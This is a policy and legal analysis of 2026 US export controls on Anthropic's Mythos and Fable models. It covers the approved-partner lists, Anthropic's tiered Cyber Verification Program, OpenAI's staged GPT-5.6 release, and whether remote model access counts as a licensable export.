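When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1 on September 1, foreign partners evidently still had to wait for access to the new Mythos model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was available only through trusted access programs. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that these programs served vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. tbreak added that only a set of US organizations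 had Mythos 5.1 at the time, and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Anthropic had described the situation in almost the same terms two months earlier, on June 30.

ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, so the exclusion of foreign bodies was not absolute, but it is unclear how many of the other foreign Glasswing partners got the model back, or when. The announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* record that US organizations regained access but include no similar notice for foreign ones.

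#### Who approves users now

In a larger change on October 6, Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously given security professionals looser safeguards on weaker Claude models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

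| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Who reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | Anthropic with the US government |

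Anthropic mentions the government's involvement only for the highest tier. It says most operators of critical infrastructure do not need that tier because Defense Access suits them. The power companies and banks that had to be on a cabinet-level official's list in June can therefore now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, and it aims to answer within two days. It aims to answer Red Team Access applications within two weeks but sets no target for Specialized Access, because the joint reviews take longer.

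Applicants also know what they have to show, which nobody did with Annex A. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can offer proof such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Its staff must have passed background checks and must work on devices the organization controls. For Defense Access, an organization must state that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from December 15. Anthropic separately verifies who the applicant is, but it asks organizations to attest to these security controls, which is weaker than an inspection.

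Defense Access does not appear to exclude foreigners. Anthropic states no citizenship requirement, accepts passports and national identity cards as proof of identity, and recognizes CHECK, a British government accreditation scheme for penetration testers. A Canadian power company that could not have been a trusted partner on June 26 can probably apply for Defense Access today. This does not prove that Anthropic approves foreign applicants as readily as American ones.

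The rules of Anthropic's cybersecurity program let individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers, apply for Defense Access, and an approved person can use Mythos on an ordinary consumer subscription. News coverage and some of Anthropic's own pages describe the arrangement more narrowly. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was available only to authorized organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise invites organizations to apply, through the cybersecurity program or a parallel one for the life sciences.

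Mythos is still not generally available, because Anthropic checks each applicant and can refuse. But Anthropic now selects applicants more by published criteria than by invitation, and it relies less on selection as a substitute for safeguards in the model. In June, partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. In the new program, the tier determines which blocks Anthropic lifts, so a hospital's security team with Defense Access could analyze malware but would need a higher tier to write exploits. Anthropic forbids some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

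Anthropic normally requires data retention for monitoring from everyone in the program, but it now lets eligible customers who already had zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. They will later be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud systems, where automated checks will run on it.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Lutnick had reserved similar discretion over his list. Anthropic once again decides whether to approve or remove most users, although the Commerce Department could still impose a new license requirement on the model.

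### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

Hours before news of the Mythos approval broke on June 26, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group that it also called trusted partners. It limited the release at the administration's request. As far as is publicly known, no export control applied to GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had been under an order.

Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. Wingrove and Metz wrote that the US government had approved them. 9to5Mac reported approval "in coordination with" the government, and Mayer Brown said only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with officials. OpenAI still ran its own launch if officials were only told the names, but its position was closer to Anthropic's under Annex A if they could reject partners. Altman's complaint about the government "picking the customers" suggests he thought officials had a real say.

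The restriction also had a different purpose. OpenAI presented the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a first stage before releasing it to ordinary customers, whereas Anthropic's partners had a version of the model that the company did not intend to sell to the general public. In that respect, Fable 5 is the better comparison for GPT-5.6, since both were meant for everyone. The government's intervention took Fable 5 away from the public three days after its launch and delayed GPT-5.6's public launch.

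OpenAI's closer equivalent to Mythos is its separate line of cybersecurity models. Axios reported on June 9 that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to these models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI had given one of the models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a large group of partners for testing, according to the TechCrunch story that Glenbrook reproduces. Before June 26, both companies had therefore already decided to vet users of their strongest hacking tools.

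OpenAI said on June 26 that it would make GPT-5.6 more widely available "in the coming weeks". It is unclear exactly when that happened, as coverage of the launch gives no firm date. Fable 5, which had been under a formal order, was back on sale within five days.

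## Whether export law supports these terms

The exemption Lutnick granted Anthropic's partners on June 26 had legal force only if the Commerce Department had the power to require a license for access to Mythos 5. If the department lacked that power, Anthropic did not need permission to serve them.

The June 12 requirement is valid only if three conditions hold. An AI model must be something the EAR can control. Giving a person remote access to the model must count as exporting or releasing it. And the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, must allow a requirement that covers every foreign person.

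The Commerce Department did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority, according to Dawn, so outside lawyers have had to work out the government's case. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face, but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay, which drew on the letter, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The claim about remote access is the weakest, because BIS had told companies roughly the opposite for years.

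### The model as a controlled item

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. They cover almost anything that is in the United States or originated there, whether or not it is on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS therefore did not have to list Mythos 5 before requiring a license for it, but the model did have to be software or technology.

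Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard essay also says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Few lawyers would doubt that sending Mythos 5's weights to Toronto would be an export.

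But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on the weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers who handle them, and hardly anyone else. Lutnick went further and required a license for the "Model". Mayer Brown writes that if he meant the model itself, this was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

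Under ECRA, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify that item. The word "models" has been in the regulatory definition of technology since at least 1996, so it cannot have referred to AI systems like these.

The government could avoid that problem by calling the model software, but the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, and excludes object code, which computers run. Weights are more like object code, since nobody writes them and people can barely interpret them. If a court classed them as object code, Anthropic could show even the weights to a foreign researcher in San Francisco without a license, although sending them abroad would still be an export.

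#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration regulated model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which added them to the export control list under the number 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Just Security quotes the Commerce Department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both say the administration then rescinded the rule, though Rozenshtein dates this too early, immediately after Trump's return to office. Mayer Brown instead describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and Reddie likewise says that BIS does not enforce the entry for weights. The regulations support the second account. As of August 17, 2026, they still contained part of the rule, a section on foreign-made model weights that refers to 4E091.

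This history helps the government somewhat, because BIS had concluded in a published regulation that weights can be controlled technology. But that regulation covered only weights, and officials would find it awkward to rely on an entry they had promised not to enforce. Lutnick does not seem to have cited the entry.

#### The exception for published software

The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" because the EAR do not cover software that is already widely disseminated. This argument looks weak. BIS treats software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic sold the public access to Fable 5 but never gave anyone a copy they could share, and it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations.

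### Remote access as an export

Lutnick expanded laws on transferring sensitive technology to target the "mere usage" of AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Whether he could legally do so depends partly on where the user is.

For a user abroad, an export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". When an engineer in Berlin sends Mythos 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model does not. For a foreign person inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which happens when the person inspects something that reveals it or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. An Indian engineer using Mythos 5 at a bank in New York sees a question and an answer, which do not reveal how the model works.

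#### What BIS told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered similar services in three advisory opinions. In October 2008 a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS replied in January 2009 that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. In 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide because it could not check its customers' nationality.

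BIS cautioned that a provider might be exporting technology if it also sent customers unpublished manuals or technical advice. A company also still needed a license for an otherwise uncontrolled service if it knew the service would directly help with certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. BIS could therefore restrict services themselves, but the published accounts of the June 12 letter do not mention Lutnick using that power.

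The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud provider whose foreign IT staff could see controlled data stored by customers. BIS decided that the provider did not need deemed-export licenses for these staff because it was not the exporter of its customers' data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). This opinion helps Anthropic least because the model belongs to Anthropic, not its customers.

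BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) comes closest to the Mythos case. The company that requested it let customers use fully featured software on a server without downloading it, and BIS found "no export of software". Even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs this way without a license. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

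The weight these opinions carry is debatable. Latham & Watkins notes that each one depends on its facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. Under the EAR, companies also should not treat an advisory opinion as a decision that an item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) explained that this means only that an opinion does not settle whether BIS or another agency controls the item.

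The government's better answer is that Mythos 5 does something the earlier services did not. In 2014, BIS described a user who sends data to a server and gets the same data back in processed form. A Mythos user can send one sentence and get back a working exploit that neither the user nor Anthropic had before. The government can also point to BIS's 2014 statement that "there may be export of technology in this context". But BIS did not explain when, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on the opinions, which are still on BIS's website.

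#### The 2016 rule on release

BIS revised its definition of "release" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). It dropped older wording under which a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment could count as a release, because a person who sees equipment does not necessarily learn any technology from it. Some commenters wanted the rule to say that "actual access" counts and "theoretical access" does not. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear and extra words would complicate the text.

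Under this definition, the model is not released to an ordinary Mythos 5 user. The Harvard essay calls the opposite view "a considerable stretch". If the essay is right, Lutnick had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States, including the foreign staff of American partners whom he exempted on June 26.

#### Distillation

The government would most likely reply that using a model can amount to obtaining it, because a rival can copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract abilities from Claude this way, so the company would find it hard to dismiss the risk in court.

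The Harvard essay responds by citing BIS's rule on object code. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code, slowly and imperfectly. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

The comparison is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But distillation requires mass querying, and even then it copies some of a model's abilities, not its weights. The risk of distillation could justify requiring a license for rival AI developers or for customers who send millions of questions, but it does little to justify requiring one for a German utility that checks its own code for flaws.

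#### Software keys

The government may have a better textual argument in a rule that BIS added in December 2024. Under section 734.19(b), a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorization as the software itself. If exporting Mythos 5 requires a license, and a login counts as a key to it, then giving a login to an engineer in Berlin also requires a license.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Lutnick relied on this rule, and there are good objections to treating a login as a key under it. The rule refers to "software license keys", which suggests programs the user already has and needs permission to run. BIS said in 2014 that using a program on a server involves no export of software. If every login counted as a key, any online service built on controlled software would need a license for its foreign customers, and BIS would have reversed its 2014 position without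 saying so.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to ECRA as a category separate from exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate had still not passed it on June 25, the day before Lutnick approved the trusted partners, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage.

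Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that current law does not reach remote access. If it did, the House would have had little reason to act. The Senate sponsors are not entirely consistent. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, says only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. In a statement that Latham & Watkins quotes, McCormick went further, saying BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign users train AI on American chips over the internet.

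A pending bill is weak evidence of what an older law means, since lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the bill as clarifying the authority of BIS. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, and renting a chip does not provide the kind of answers that Mythos 5 gives. Still, the House's definition would fit the June 12 order almost exactly, and Lutnick issued that order without it.

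#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein offers a way around the problem of release, which is to treat the model's answer as the controlled item instead of the model. If a foreign user gets an answer from Mythos 5 on how to build or operate controlled hacking equipment, that answer may be "technology", because it is information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Anthropic plainly releases the answer, since the user reads it on a screen. The 2014 remark about a possible "export of technology" fits this theory.

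The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick did not write his order this way. He named the models rather than particular answers, and he did not specify any controlled items that the answers would help someone develop or use. Most answers also have nothing to do with such items. For example, a Canadian who asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract receives no controlled technology under any reading.

Rozenshtein sees this difficulty too. He thinks the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as preventive, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. This is the government's best argument about outputs, and it is stronger for Mythos 5, which Lutnick exempted first, than for Fable 5, which still had its cybersecurity filters.

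### A worldwide requirement

Even if using Mythos 5 counts as receiving an export, Lutnick needed authority to require a license for every foreign person. He cited section 744.22(b), which he could use immediately but which concerns a short list of countries. He also cited section 4817(b)(1), which has no such list but seems to require a process that BIS did not follow.

#### Military intelligence

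Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and includes countries such as Iran and North Korea by reference to other lists. It defines the restricted users as intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

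Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but says it is "without precedent" to rest a worldwide requirement on that fear. A worldwide requirement also covers users that are not military-intelligence organizations, such as a hospital in Toronto. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. This complaint is less damaging, because the regulation also applies where an item might reach a military-intelligence organization, whatever the organization does with it.

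The government can answer that diversion depends on where an item ends up. A GRU officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, or connect through a Canadian internet address to hide their location. The regulation lets BIS require a license because of the risk of diversion to the listed countries, and does not limit the requirement to exports sent there directly. On this reading, BIS could lawfully control sales to Canada.

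The argument works equally well for every country and every customer. If a theoretical front company is enough, neither the list of countries nor the word "specific" limits anything. Just Security notes that BIS has usually issued is-informed letters about dealings with specific counterparties. The regulation refers to specific exports, not specific items, and on June 12 Lutnick covered every export of both models. This undercuts the defense someone could offer that naming two models made by one company is specific enough.

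The June 26 letter makes the breadth of the original restriction harder to defend. Lutnick accepted that the foreign employees of more than 100 organizations posed no unacceptable risk, apparently regardless of nationality. This suggests that he could have judged recipients one by one from the start, though he could respond that Anthropic's promises and the vetting of partners had since changed the risk.

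#### Emerging technology

Section 4817 is worded more broadly. It directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". It does not restrict those controls to particular countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

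The obstacle is that, under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Secretary may use this power only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection calls for an interagency process involving the Defense, State and Energy departments, among others. The process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States. It must also include public notice and comment.

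Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the law did not require an interagency review. He may have reasoned that an interim control would be useless if officials had to collect public comments first, because a hostile government could copy a dangerous technology in the meantime.

The text does not clearly support his conclusion, though the concern is sensible. Congress set out two steps, in which the agencies first identify a technology and the Secretary then controls it. An interim letter lets the Secretary take the second step before finishing a detailed regulation, but it does not obviously let the government skip the first. The government would have a better case if it had identified AI models of this kind in an earlier process, but Lutnick is not reported to have pointed to one.

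The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials". Section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use the emerging-technology power on anything described in that part of IEEPA. The Harvard essay overlooks this clause when it says that the EAR, unlike IEEPA, have no such limit. If Fable 5's answers are informational materials, as one lawsuit argues, Lutnick could not control them under section 4817, but section 744.22 has no matching clause.

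#### Other powers

Another law might not have worked better. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on IEEPA and are subject to its limit on regulating informational materials. The Harvard essay also considers a 2019 emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology, but that order was designed for imports.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly route within export law by publishing technical criteria for models of concern under 0Y521, a temporary control category. Every developer would then know which models needed a license, but BIS would still have to show that remote access is an export.

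### What each failure would mean for the June 26 terms

A court could accept only part of the government's case, so the June 26 exemption could be essential, partly useful or without effect. The table lists the main possibilities for Mythos 5.

| If a court held that... | Who still needed a license under the June 12 order | What the June 26 exemption changed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model is not an item under the EAR in any form | Nobody | Nothing |
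| Only the weights are controlled, or remote access is not an export | Anthropic's foreign staff who handle the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | It freed Anthropic's own staff; the partners had not needed it |
| Only certain answers are controlled technology | Foreign users who receive those answers | It let partners' foreign engineers receive them |
| Section 744.22 reaches only the named countries, and section 4817 does not apply | Users in those countries, and probably their citizens elsewhere | It mattered for a Chinese engineer at a listed bank, but not for a Canadian one |
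| Lutnick's whole theory is right | Every foreign person, and every user abroad | All that Lutnick said it did |

The second row seems the most likely outcome, given the advisory opinions and the 2016 rule. If so, Annex A had almost no legal effect. Anthropic could lawfully have served its foreign Glasswing partners throughout June, including those Lutnick left off the list, as long as it kept the weights in the United States.

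Ignoring the letter would still have been risky for Anthropic. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company would have had to break his order and hope a court agreed with its lawyers. An invalid order can therefore have much the same effect as a valid one until someone challenges it.

Without a valid power to require licenses again, Lutnick would lose his main way of enforcing Anthropic's promises to cooperate on standards and report malicious activity. Those promises, already voluntary in name, would become voluntary in practice, though Anthropic could still choose to keep them.

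### Questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked twelve questions, many of them about the same weaknesses. In the letter, from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked him to name every law he had relied on and to give the factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. They cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for that process; the requirement appears a few lines earlier.

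The members also asked whether public models from other developers, including open-weight models that anyone can download, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They asked whether other developers had received similar letters or soon would, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria.

The members wanted a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick approved the trusted partners. It is unclear whether he replied. In the quoted parts of his June 26 letter, he referred only to "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards", which does not answer their questions about criteria. Kessler answered the question about interagency review in testimony in July.

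### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

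Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. It disputed that using a model over the internet counts as a release of the model, and it claimed that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

Mayer Brown mentions that Legion has employees in Canada. This may be important because Lutnick's order covered them directly, so the government could not blame Anthropic for their loss of Fable 5. The order never required a license for Legion's American staff in the United States. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for that.

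Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion could use Fable 5 again from July 1. No ruling or dismissal seems to have been reported since.

The withdrawal gave the government a strong argument for dismissal but did not automatically end the case. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and Legion had asked a judge to cancel an order that no longer applied. Legion could reply that a defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the conduct at issue, especially if it remains free to resume it. Lutnick had written that the department could require licenses again. He had also imposed and lifted the controls within 18 days, too short a time for most courts to reach a decision.

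## Whether the approved list amounts to licensing AI models

In his June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted the trusted partners from needing a license, so in a narrow sense he did not license anyone. Critics who call the arrangement a licensing system mean that the US government now decides in practice who may use the most capable AI models, and when. Ten days before Lutnick imposed the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

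### The June arrangement and the features of a license

In an ordinary licensing system, people need permission before they do something and face a penalty if they do it without permission. Officials judge each applicant against a standard, follow a set procedure and allow an appeal. A drug company, for example, needs Food and Drug Administration approval before it sells a new drug in the United States. It knows what kind of evidence to submit and can contest a refusal.

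The table compares the June 12 order and the June 26 approval, taken together, with these five features.

| Feature | Present in June? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Partly | Lutnick acted three days after the launch and required a license only for foreign persons and users abroad |
| Penalty | Yes | He threatened criminal and civil penalties |
| Standard | None published | He referred to diversion risks and "appropriate safeguards" |
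| Procedure | Barely | Anthropic could apply through an online portal, but the approval followed private talks |
| Appeal | None reported | Neither Anthropic nor an unlisted organization had a stated way to contest a decision |

Anthropic never formally needed permission to serve Americans in the United States, but it restored access to Mythos 5 only for organizations that Lutnick had approved. The June 12 order resembled a product recall, since the model was already in use, but the June 26 list worked much more like permission in advance. An American power company that was not on the list had nowhere to apply and no way of knowing what it would have to show to be approved.

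Lutnick could therefore compel Anthropic, but he offered almost nothing that would help a company comply or object. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The June 12 order was post-hoc, but whether it was arbitrary is harder to judge because the Commerce Department has not published its evaluation of the models.

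A licensing system also normally covers a whole industry, but Lutnick's two letters covered two models from one company. Taken alone, the list is better described as a set of exceptions to a ban on Anthropic. Whether the United States now licenses AI models depends on how the administration treated other developers and on the executive order.

### The June 2 executive order

Trump nearly signed a different order, but on May 21 he canceled an Oval Office event with technology executives because he disliked the text, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full.

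In section 3, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Lutnick's "Covered Models" is a separate term that meant only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

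The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to select those partners, whereas press summaries had suggested that the developer chose them alone.

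Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and security firms on September 1. It could give the government access from August 2, and officials would have the 30 days until the release to test the model and help choose which banks and firms receive it. Trump set no limit on how long a model may then stay with the trusted partners before the public gets it, and this second wait could matter more to a company that wants to sell to everyone. He also did not specify what happens if officials find a problem during the 30 days.

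Trump did not define "trusted partner" in the order. He said only that early access is meant to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A large bank, a small water company and a foreign supplier to either could all fit that description.

#### The disclaimer in section 3(c)

Trump wrote in section 3(c) of the order that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. This disclaimer covers only the powers created by section 3, and in section 5 Trump preserved agencies' existing authority under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law when he required a license ten days later, so he did not violate the order, though his case under export law may have weaknesses.

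Anthropic could not have enforced the disclaimer because, under the standard clause in section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can assert in court against the government.

The Commerce Department also had only a small part in the order. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency in charge of section 3 and required them to consult Commerce through the head of its standards institute. He did not mention BIS. Lutnick's Annex A and the order's trusted partners therefore had separate legal origins, even though officials used the same phrase for both within a month.

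Early readers disagreed about how much the disclaimer mattered. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* concluded that it "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but that the same section "builds the scaffolding" for mandatory review by creating a government test for dangerous abilities. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". The firm also considered it significant that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial products.

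### Whether the system is voluntary in name only

The fullest argument that the US has a hidden licensing system is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created one, but argues that several steps together let Trump decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

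Conner's best evidence concerns OpenAI, because no export control was in force against it. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A company that waits for government approval before selling an ordinary commercial product is behaving as if it needs a license. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE.

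Conner infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is plausible, but OpenAI mentions no threat in the statements he quotes. A company may have other reasons to agree to a short delay, including government contracts and concern about misuse. A source familiar with the later framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which is weaker pressure than a fine.

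Commentators who want more AI regulation and commentators who want less have reached the same conclusion as Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the Mythos approval by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, says its writer correctly predicted that the order would create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left group Third Way, favors mandatory vetting of AI models and treats a standing government veto over releases as "already the status quo".

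The administration replies that it dealt quickly with one specific security risk. Sacks had said that officials acted reluctantly over one jailbreak, and Lutnick restored the trusted partners' access after two weeks. Officials have also continued to describe their approach as cooperative. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reported on October 1 that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was warning against government overregulation of AI and urging closer collaboration with industry.

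This is a reasonable defense of the June 12 order as an emergency measure, but it does not explain why the government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6. Nobody has publicly identified a comparable flaw in that model, and the government made its request before the public had used it.

The dispute is about whether Trump's framework and export law together amount to a licensing system. The framework sets out a process but no penalty, so developers can decline to take part. Export law does carry penalties, though BIS has published no standard for applying it to AI models. A developer will treat a request under the framework as mandatory if it expects an export order for refusing. So far, one company has received such an order, and there is no public case of another being punished for refusing a request.

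The motive behind the June 12 order also affects the answer. Transformer's commentator suspected that officials were not very alarmed by Fable 5 and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If that is right, the order was an abuse of power against one company, and it is weaker evidence of a licensing system that applies to other developers. Conner cites the same feud to argue that the administration has not earned the benefit of the doubt. But he grants that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

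### Arguments for and against approved lists

#### A head start for defenders

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in software that most hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers and defenders start looking at the same time, and the attackers need to find only one flaw. Giving the model to the software's maker a month earlier would let the company fix the flaw and send out an update before most attackers have a tool as good, which would protect hospitals that never used the model.

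Anthropic had used this reasoning for Project Glasswing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, applies it to the June 2 order. The institute points out that OpenAI already gave trusted defenders early access through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and argues that Trump's framework makes such programs more uniform. The government also learns earlier what new models can do.

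An approved list also gives officials an option between ignoring a dangerous model and banning it. After the 18-day shutdown, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for options of this kind. Kate Koren saw the June 26 letter as a practical interim step. That view is fair if the alternative on June 26 was to keep Mythos 5 off for everyone. But before June 12, Anthropic had been free to give the model to any Glasswing partner, American or foreign, and compared with that, the list was a loss for defenders.

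#### The defenders left out

Early access for software makers protects other organizations only where they use those makers' software. A hospital may have an old patient database that a contractor wrote for it, or a badly configured network. No supplier will send an update for those, so the hospital would need its own access to a strong model, or a service that uses one.

Trump seems to have recognized this in section 2 of his order. He told Homeland Security to help critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organizations are the least likely to appear on a list that reportedly included many Fortune 500 companies. They also have the smallest security teams, so they might gain the most from a model that does expert work.

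More than 80 security executives and specialists signed the open letter of June 14, which demanded that the restrictions end altogether. At that time there was no approved list, and all defenders were cut off. Defenders not on the list still had no access to Mythos 5 after June 26, so the letter's demand remained unmet for them.

Washington's role also creates a problem for foreign defenders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the US government previews covered models before any other trusted partner, and that the threshold for coverage is classified. An allied government may therefore not be able to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, let alone whether its own power companies could qualify for early access.

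Secret lists also invite favoritism. Conner imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but without a published standard, an excluded organization could not prove that officials had treated it unfairly.

#### How well a list keeps attackers out

An approved list works only while attackers lack a comparable model. Anthropic's tests in June showed that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find the simple flaws described in the Amazon report, but not that it could match Mythos 5 at harder tasks. As open models improve, approved users' head start over attackers shrinks. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so no government can revoke a user's access.

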